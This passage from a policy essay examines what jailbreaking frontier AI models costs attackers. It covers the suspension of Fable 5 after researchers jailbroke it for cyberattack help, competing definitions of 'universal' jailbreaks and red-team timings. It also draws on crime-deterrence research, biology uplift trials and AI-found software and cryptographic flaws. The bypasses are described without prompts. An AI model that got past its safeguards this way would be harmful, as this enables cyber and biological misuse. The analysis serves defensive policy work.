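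CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes why the government intervened. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness or take the model offline. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". In the administration's view, if the safeguards of such a capable model could be bypassed, that was reason enough to withdraw it until Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

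Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company said that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that it had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, halt nearly all new releases by leading AI companies.

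On 30 June, when the government lifted the order, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the earlier statement had not mentioned. Anthropic gave the same problem to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

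If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little or no new capability, and it would rate at or near the bottom of the scale however easy it was to find. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale, but CNAS, which had no model to sell, also recommends that the government consider whether attackers could already do what a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

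There was still a case for caution in the first days, because officials could not yet know whether a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one. The Institute's testers took about two days to extend their own attack on Fable 5 from single answers to tasks with several steps. Waiting for proof of serious harm may mean acting too late, although a government that withdrew a model after every bypass would soon have withdrawn them all.

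Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Researchers also demonstrated jailbreaks in public. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to one such claim by saying that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also pointed out that bypassing the model's refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. Someone can therefore defeat one safeguard and truthfully call the model jailbroken while the strongest protections remain in place.

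### What counted as universal

Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Three days earlier, its system card had quoted the Institute as saying that its testers developed a jailbreak within a few hours. That jailbreak got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws and other offensive security topics. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

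The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its tests included complete multi-step attacks. The Institute's jailbreak covered several topics, but not in enough depth to meet that standard.

Other definitions are looser. The Institute's 2025 report calls an attack universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in one subject and tests only answers in a chat. The Institute's first jailbreak might have qualified under either definition, depending on how often it worked. Even the statement of 12 June is worded more loosely than the system card, referring to unblocking "a wide range of cyber capabilities".

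CNAS proposes scoring the depth of a jailbreak separately, from single answers through longer conversations to long tasks that the AI carries out itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, and adding one would have made the disagreement easier to see. Depth also matters for deciding who is dangerous, because an expert hacker can use separate answers, while a novice may need the AI to carry out the whole attack.

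The Institute's finding does not contradict FAR.AI's either. FAR.AI ran fixed attacks on Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. The Institute tested the launch version with both manual and automated methods, and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. It warned that its times did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its other tests, because it had little time to adapt its methods to long tasks. The "few hours" for Fable 5 and the six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore do not show which model is more robust, especially since the GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked on tasks with several steps.

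### A novice, a criminal group and a state

The ten-minute result is the most worrying when the attacker is a novice, because exploiting a public weakness may take little more than finding the instructions. Safeguards that took six and seven hours to defeat offer more protection, as long as nobody shares the jailbreak. Money is a weak barrier at these prices. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has just under $30,000 and could pay $14,200 twice, but probably lacks FAR.AI's tools and the knowledge to judge the answers. With an open-weight model, someone else can remove the safeguards, and the novice only needs a way to run the altered copy.

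A criminal group can hire someone with the skill to jailbreak a model. RAND's level-three operation has ten experienced professionals and several months, so seven hours of expert work would hardly affect its plans. One expert's jailbreak can serve every member, much as trained specialists answered questions for Boko Haram's fighters. The group must keep opening new accounts after bans and finding new jailbreaks after fixes, or switch to a weaker model. None of the four measures includes this continuing effort, although it may determine whether the group keeps using the system.

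None of the figures is nearly high enough to exclude a state. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers against hacking to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. RAND describes a standard state operation as 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million, which is enough to rent all the computing power that OpenAI reported using in its search. A state might prefer to use its own specialists, or try to steal the model's weights and avoid the safeguards. Against such an attacker, a high attack cost mainly gives the company more time to notice the attempt and respond.

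## Do higher costs keep offenders away?

An attack that requires $14,200, or seven hours of an expert's time, excludes only people who do not have that much or who decide that the result is not worth it. Red teams can measure what an attack requires, but not whether someone will decide to attempt it. Economists and criminologists have studied such decisions for more than half a century, mostly in crimes that are common enough to count, such as theft and drug dealing.

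### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime like any other choice about how to use time and money. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity. On this account, differences in costs and benefits explain why some people offend, without assuming that offenders have special motives.

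Becker writes the expected utility of an offence, meaning the average satisfaction it brings, as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U translates money into satisfaction. For someone who cares only about averages, the formula reduces to Y − pf. If we split the income into a gain G and an attack cost C, and call the value of the best alternative W, that person offends when

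G − C − pf > W

Suppose a burglar expects to steal $5,000 from a shop after spending $1,000 on tools and preparation. The chance of conviction is 5%, the punishment is equivalent to losing $40,000, and honest work would pay $800 over the same week. The burglary is worth $5,000 − $1,000 − (5% × $40,000) = $2,000 on average, which is more than $800, so the burglar goes ahead. If better locks raise the attack cost to $2,500, the burglary is worth only $500 and the burglar chooses honest work instead.

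The cost threshold for this burglar is $2,200. For one who expects to steal $20,000, it is $17,200 even though the locks are the same, so a defender can't determine the threshold from the lock alone.

The best alternative may also be a crime. If the first burglar could make $1,500 by stealing a car, the better locks would lead to a car theft instead of a burglary. Becker allows for this displacement by making the number of offences also depend on the punishments for competing offences.

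The model also separates the chance of punishment from its severity. Doubling the chance to 10% and halving the punishment to $20,000 leaves the average loss unchanged, but Becker cites estimates for seven serious US crimes in which the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of punishment. In the model, this means that offenders on balance like taking risks. A 10% rise in either the chance or the severity generally cut offences by less than 10%. These estimates compare US states, which differ in many other ways, so they are weak evidence of cause and effect. If they are right, an AI company may deter more misuse by catching many offenders than by punishing a few severely.

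### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect some basic precaution, yet most seem to come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that this is because a criminal who attacks a million users has to make a profit on average across all of them, including those without the weakness the attack exploits. Security advice usually assumes a determined attacker who will find a user's weakest point.

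In the paper's example, a criminal can get into some bank customers' accounts by knowing their dog's name. Suppose it costs 50 cents to find out one customer's dog's name, and the name opens one account in a thousand, which holds $200. The criminal has to look up a thousand names on average to find that account, so each successful break-in costs $500 rather than 50 cents. Across a million users, the criminal would spend $500,000 to steal $200,000.

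The result would be very different if the criminal knew in advance which customers relied on their dogs' names. A defender can therefore raise the attack cost by making vulnerable targets hard to identify, even if they are no harder to break into. The result would also change if an AI system could look up the names for a fraction of a cent each.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, such as bulk email, from those that take effort for each victim. Bulk attacks reach far more people, so an attacker who works on victims one at a time has to choose unusually valuable ones. That is possible only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and attackers can tell who has it.

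Herley (2016) acknowledges a limit to this argument in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, saying that defending against every possible attack is unsuitable for financial crime against two billion users but appropriate where a system needs very high assurance. A fraudster who uses a jailbroken AI model to write scam messages belongs to the first case and may give up if each message costs too much. Someone who wants to use the model to plan one massacre belongs to the second, because they need only one success and their gains don't have to exceed their costs on average.

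### Attackers who reuse old tools

If attackers avoid unprofitable work, they should also put off building new tools while the old ones still earn money. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) tested this idea on attacks against ordinary computers. In the model, attackers pay a large fixed cost to develop an exploit, a working attack on a particular software flaw, and very little to keep using it.

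Suppose an exploit costs $30,000 to develop and earns $2 from each computer it opens. A gang whose existing exploit opens 100,000 computers gains nothing from a second exploit for the same version of the program, since it would open the same computers. As owners install updates, the old exploit stops working on their computers, and a new one becomes profitable only when it can open more than 15,000 computers that the old one no longer can. The full model also discounts future income, which makes the attacker wait longer.

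To check these predictions, the researchers used records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Each record paired one attack with a later one. Several patterns fitted the theory:

- Attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. The one exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and so cost next to nothing.
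- They preferred flaws that were easy to exploit reliably.
- A computer was more likely to face a repeat of the old attack than an attack on a different flaw until about 800 days had passed. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, so other factors clearly matter too. Allodi and colleagues also consider whether the pattern arises because the few people skilled enough to write exploits have no time to write more, rather than because attackers choose not to. They think this is less likely, because many sellers compete in underground exploit markets, but they can't rule it out with their data.

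The gang in the example has no reason to pay $30,000 while its old exploit still works, but a defence that stopped that exploit would give it one, so a defender can't assume the gang would never pay that much. Criminals who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards, by contrast, update their few methods quickly. The model also leaves out specialist groups that prepare a separate attack for each of a few valuable targets, as a state probably would.

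### Engine immobilisers

Studies of crimes that became harder show more directly how offenders respond. In the early 1990s, European car thieves often hot-wired cars, starting the engine without a key. An engine immobiliser prevents this by electronically blocking the car's circuits when the key is not in the ignition. Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers to different models at different times from 1995, and the European Union made them compulsory in all new cars from October 1998.

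*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used these different starting dates to separate the effect of the device from the general trend in car theft. It compared theft rates for 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, adjusting for the calendar year, the car's age, its year of manufacture and differences between models. Thieves stole cars with the device 72% less often, but stole older cars without it 26% more often than before, so the estimated net reduction was 46%.

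About a third of the gain therefore came at the expense of people with older cars, although the estimate of this displacement is imprecise. The percentages are approximate because the researchers read them directly from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls. The exact conversion gives a fall of about 51% instead of 72%, and a rise of about 30% instead of 26%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2015), reports a net reduction of 40%.

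The effect lasted throughout the ten years the researchers could observe. Thieves could still steal the key or take the car on a truck, but few seem to have switched to these methods. It took about ten years for some to learn to start the engine by reprogramming the car's electronics, which takes preparation and technical knowledge. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so there was no sign that car thieves had moved to motorcycles. The researchers did not check whether thieves had moved to less similar crimes, such as burglary.

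The effect varied greatly by type of car. Theft fell by roughly 70% for the two cheapest classes, by about a third for compact and mid-size cars, and by only 16% for executive cars, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Dutch police investigators thought the device mostly stopped people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out. Professionals who stole cars to sell had more reason to find a way round it. The device thus excluded most amateurs and few professionals, as a threshold between tiers of attacker should.

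The immobiliser cost about €50 per car. In the published version, preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars, at a total cost of €1,700. The working paper cites estimates that a car theft costs society €5,000 to €12,000, so the rule was worthwhile even though it barely protected the most attractive cars.

Evidence from the United States, where no such rule applied, supports the same conclusion. Vehicle theft there fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. In *The great American car crime decline*, Farrell (2025) found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers fell by 80% compared with a matched group of vehicles without them. The decline began with new, secure vehicles and spread as these replaced older ones. Farrell attributes its slow pace to a continuing arms race between manufacturers and thieves.

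### Controls on drug ingredients

Methamphetamine producers need particular chemicals, called precursors. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted their supply. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the disruption. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%.

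The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially even while the drug was scarce. If methamphetamine users or dealers had committed much of that crime, we would expect it to have fallen, unless the same people carried on offending in other ways.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker later studied US state laws that required a prescription for medicines containing a methamphetamine precursor. The laws could reduce the number of small laboratories but had no detectable effect on the price of the drug, perhaps because production moved to other states or countries. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised criminals and foreign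 nationals became more involved after similar controls took effect. Arrests and non-fatal poisonings did not clearly change.

None of these studies gives a percentage for displacement comparable to the 26% for older cars, but the unchanged prices suggest that displacement was nearly complete in the American states. A drug user whose local producer closes can buy from someone else, whereas a joyrider who cannot start a car usually has no supplier to turn to. The controls raised costs for amateurs, and their customers may have moved to larger and better-organised groups as a result. Midgette and Reuter (2024) add that synthetic drugs are hard to control because producers can choose from many substitute ingredients.

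### Attacks for hire

In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, with prices starting at a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to disrupt an online game or a school exam, and some wrongly believe that using these services is legal.

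Police in several countries have tried to close this market. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, adjusting for seasons and underlying growth, and looked for sudden drops that matched known events. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022. Both teams relied partly on attacks recorded by decoy computers, and Vu's team worked with the police on the campaign it assessed.

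| Event | Date | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum Hack Forums closes its section for such services | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a booter | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
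| Sentences in the Mirai case, and other actions | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 sites | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 49 web addresses | December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more | May 2023 | Minimal | None | Vu and colleagues |

The longest drop followed a private forum's decision to close, rather than a police raid. Customers had used the forum to find sellers, so the closure made sellers harder to find without changing the price of an attack. Search effort is part of the attack cost, and an organisation that controls the usual meeting place can raise that cost cheaply.

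Displacement wiped out most of these gains within weeks. Collier and colleagues found that when one service failed, others often took on its customers and the total stayed the same. The FBI seized 15 sites in 2018 but left many alternatives. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 such sites in a search. After the first wave in 2022, more than half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day. Visits to the reopened sites were 80–90% lower, yet the number of attacks recovered, so many customers had presumably gone elsewhere. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the campaign, *Taking Down Booters*, reports that attacks in some cases rose above their earlier level.

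Cars and booters differ in where defenders raised the cost. An immobiliser stays in the car for its whole life, and a thief has to defeat one in every car. A police seizure imposes a one-time cost on the booter's seller, who can register a new address in a day and spread the expense over thousands of customers, so the buyer still pays a few dollars.

#### Warnings to potential customers

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people in Britain who looked for these services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. In Becker's terms, the advertisements raised the probability of punishment that customers expected without changing the cost of an attack.

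Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds and report that the effect vanished shortly after the advertisements stopped. Similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. During the later operation the agency also ran fake booters, which collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Some operators left the market, and discussions on forums and chat channels suggested that customers felt less safe as the actions accumulated. But their unease did not keep the number of attacks down.

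### Attackers who do not want money

Becker's model can apply to terrorists even though they do not usually expect a financial profit. Its income term, Y, includes "psychic" income, which can cover revenge, status or service to a cause. But if we can assign any value to any motive, the model can explain every attack after the event without predicting any. A defender therefore needs evidence about how strongly terrorists respond to cost.

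#### The case that they ignore the price

Suppose the burglar from the earlier example wants to destroy the shop for a cause and values success at $1 million. The same formula gives a cost threshold of $997,200. No realistic lock would discourage this person, who would run out of money long before the attack stopped being worth the cost. Punishment would also deter them less, and hardly at all if they intended to die.

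The argument about average profit also fails for attackers who aren't seeking profit. A gang that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may go bankrupt, but a terrorist group may consider the one success worth all the failures. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, kept working on biological weapons after repeated failures. Outside sponsors can also pay for attacks that a group couldn't afford.

Enforcement can even provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for about four weeks while they fell in most other countries. Collier and colleagues presume that the extra attacks were reprisals. Booter customers are not terrorists, but if the presumption is right, some people with a grievance attack more when the authorities act against them, which a model based on profit would not predict.

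#### The case that they give up or choose simpler means

Ideological attackers still have budgets, and a few thousand dollars in added costs would probably have hindered several of the jihadi cells that Oftedal studied, however determined they were. Higher costs work on such attackers by exhausting their funds, so a defender needs to know how much money they have but doesn't have to guess how committed they are.

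Several of the experiments suggest that people who are not seeking a profit also respond to higher costs. Joyriders want entertainment or transport, and they seem to have responded to immobilisers more than the professionals did. Methamphetamine users used much less when the drug became scarce and expensive, although one might expect them to pay almost anything. A search advertisement apparently deterred teenagers from paying for denial-of-service attacks.

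These examples apply best to people with weak motives, since giving up an evening of joyriding is much easier than abandoning a cause. Nobody interviewed the joyriders who had stopped, so the result for them is inferred from the types of car stolen and supported by investigators' opinions. This result gives some reason to think that casual misusers of an AI system will give up when the work becomes tedious, but it is weak evidence about anyone as committed as the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

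Controls on the ingredients of explosives come closer to the right test. Since September 2014, European Union rules have restricted sales to the public of several chemicals that bomb-makers use. In the following years many jihadi attackers in Europe used knives and vehicles, perhaps because bombs had become harder to make. But the Islamic State was urging its supporters to use those weapons at the time, and some might have preferred them anyway. The attackers in Paris in November 2015 and in Brussels in March 2016 had home-made explosives despite the rules. As with methamphetamine, an organised network could obtain ingredients that a lone amateur might not have been able to get. There have been too few such attacks for a comparison like the one van Ours and Vollaard made with hundreds of thousands of cars, so the size of any effect is unknown.

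#### When a simpler attack does more harm

A determined group that switches weapons instead of giving up may still do much less damage. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of causing an epidemic that would kill 10,000 people, which is an average of 100 deaths. If a high attack cost makes it turn to a bombing with a 50% chance of killing 20 people, the average falls by 90%, to ten deaths, even though the number of attackers and attacks stays the same.

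This reasoning depends on the group having had a real chance of succeeding with the more dangerous weapon. If its chance of causing the epidemic was only 0.05%, the expected toll was five deaths, and switching to the bomb doubles it. In Aum's case, a barrier that ended the biological work in 1990 would have removed the risk that the cult eventually succeeded with it, but might also have freed money and staff several years earlier for nerve gas, which did kill people.

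## How much does AI lower the cost of an attack?

A safeguard on an AI system can push a group towards a cruder weapon only if the system would have made the better weapon easier to build. To find out whether it would, a defender needs to know what the same people could do with search engines, textbooks and the software they already have. If a project takes 100 hours with those tools and 80 hours with an AI system, a safeguard that takes 20 hours to defeat wipes out the saving, and one that takes 200 hours would make no further difference. A safeguard that takes much longer to defeat matters only where the system saves a great deal of work or lets attackers do something they otherwise could not.

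Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. They give one group AI and the internet, give another the internet alone, and compare the results. Assigning people at random should make the two groups about equally able at the start. In 2024, trials by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift in planning a biological attack, but the models they tested were much weaker than today's.

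The baseline also changes as developers release open-weight models. Once people can download one, defenders should count it among the existing tools when they judge the next model. Comparing a model with the internet alone measures the effect of AI as a whole, but a company deciding whether to release another model also needs to compare it with the models people already have.

### Writing a plan

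The largest gains appear in work done at a desk. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step lab instructions) for recovering a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9.

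Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. It would imply that about 34% of the AI group wrote a feasible protocol if 10% of the internet group did, and about 82% if 50% did.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on difficult biology problems solved at a computer. Novices using AI answered over 17% correctly, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is again a ratio of odds, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high.

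The study had 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems over two months, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. The results for six of the eight sets of problems therefore come from the same ten people.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the results don't show how well experts would do with AI. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them.

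### Doing the work in a laboratory

A feasible protocol still needs someone who can carry it out. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this ability in 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial. Earlier laboratory trials had involved ten people or fewer.

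The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The AI models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help an attacker who had already defeated those safeguards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

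The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
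| A typical task, estimated by pooling all five tasks | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate in the last row is more sensitive, but the team devised it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

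There were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But the gain in writing protocols clearly did not carry over in full. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group would have finished. That is almost four times the other group's rate, well outside the trial's interval.

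#### Why the plans did not turn into results

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had also frequently recommended the wrong materials or the wrong method for assembling DNA, mistakes that a novice had little chance of noticing. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so the part of the measured barrier that came from unreliable AI advice in 2025 has been shrinking since.

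Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills and that security specialists should not rely on inexperience to stop it. The trial lends this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder, and five finished all three core tasks. But nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus, and Active Site had supplied the laboratory and the materials.

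Skill at using AI may have mattered too, though the evidence conflicts. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, people who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither team assigned people at random to heavy or light use, so the heavier users may have been better at the work anyway.

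Developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running, according to a post by one of its organisers published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the organiser proposes running such trials about twice a year. The trial's result describes AI as of mid-2025, and it would have to be repeated to measure current models.

### Trials of trained biologists

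Developers have tested people with more training. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would guarantee failure.

The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and the 10 using an older model, Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Six biologists with the internet alone did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as a sign of notable capability.

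Average error counts can hide how close the danger is. If the 18 errors were equally likely and independent, an average of 6.6 errors would produce a flawless protocol about once in 3,700 attempts, an average of 4.3 about once in 140, and an average of 1.8 about once in seven. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why a long run of failed plans may be weak evidence about the next model. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would still be far from a working virus.

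For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an exercise in June 2026 on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

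No team worked without AI, so the saving depends on the graders' estimate. Six teams are also too few to prove that AI cancels out the advantage of specialist knowledge. In a separate exercise, five teams of non-experts planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high help with most stages and the least help with obtaining and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

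These exercises produced documents, whereas OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports a physical result. GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient, but the study did not compare scientists with and without AI.

### When small targets start to pay

One critical error ruins a biological protocol, but a criminal attacking thousands of computers can tolerate many errors, because each usually loses only one victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that if AI gets 10% of attempts wrong, the attacker's income falls by only about 10%.

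They describe the value of an attack with a simple formula:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Suppose a flaw in a program with a million users costs $50,000 to find and exploit, and each user is worth 10 cents to the criminal. The attack earns $100,000, a profit of $50,000. A program with 5,000 users may have weaker defences and cost only $5,000 to attack by hand, but the attack would earn just $500. So criminals leave it alone, and its users are safe despite its weak defences.

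AI can change both parts of the formula. If it finds the flaw in the small program for $100, the attack makes a profit of $400. It can also tailor the attack to each victim, for instance by reading stolen files to find what that person would pay most to keep private. If this costs 20 cents a victim and raises the average income to a dollar, the profit is 5,000 × $0.80 − $100 = $3,900. Herley's argument that criminals cannot profitably put effort into each ordinary victim assumes that a person has to do the work.

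Carlini and colleagues tested whether the prices were low enough for attacks to pay. They spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find, not counting the work of checking it or writing a working attack. An attacker would have to make more than nine cents from each user of an extension to recover that $90, and the researchers judged that such attacks did not yet pay.

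Researchers also used AI to search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. It found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. Only one of the models could reliably detect that an employee was having an affair, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or roughly $20 or more per person. That is too much for a criminal to spend on every infected computer. However, a later, smaller model had already matched the original GPT-4 at finding passwords for a hundredth of the price.

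#### What has changed since 2025

The argument depended on falling prices and treated AI as worse than human experts at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues therefore expected AI to help criminals reach small targets but to add little for states, which already had the specialists they needed. AI's disadvantage has since shrunk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. An attacker with such a model would not be limited to obscure programs.

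The price also depends on the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. The UK AI Security Institute improved this software in two weeks of experiments, without a new model, and then needed about 13% as much computing to reach the same success rate in its hacking tests.

Defenders can run the same searches, but someone has to act on the results. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, one developer fixed the problem and the rest did not reply. Large companies have security teams, but the makers of small programs have so far relied partly on being too unimportant to attack, and cheap AI removes that protection. Nine cyber risk models published in December 2025 are meant to estimate the expected losses from such changes.

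### The attack on HAWK

Among new attacks from 2026, the one with the clearest price is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's designers included researchers at the university and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by NIST.

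In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. One researcher supervised the work, mostly by managing the project. That researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures on which HAWK relies. Recovering a key of the smallest size now takes 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. The larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they are far less secure than HAWK's designers thought, and users would have to double the key size to restore the lost security. No product used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic.

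The baseline is two years of public review, in which human experts found nothing comparable. Nobody recorded how many hours they spent, so we cannot calculate how much the AI lowered the cost of the discovery. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible. The model found such a symmetry, which a patient human might also have done.

The $100,000 is the cost of a search that succeeded. Anthropic made only small gains against several other well-known schemes, so the figure is not a general price for breaking a cipher. It also leaves out the researcher's salary. An outsider would have needed access to the model too, and Anthropic allows only vetted users direct access to a successor, Mythos 5.1. With those reservations, the sum lies between the budgets RAND gives to a lone professional ($10,000) and a criminal syndicate ($1 million), and is about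 a quarter of what Lu's factoring of RSA-260 cost.

The fee leaves out the time researchers spend checking an attack. In a second project, Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, again for about $100,000. The attack needs far too much data to run in practice, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it worked. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

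### Novices or experts?

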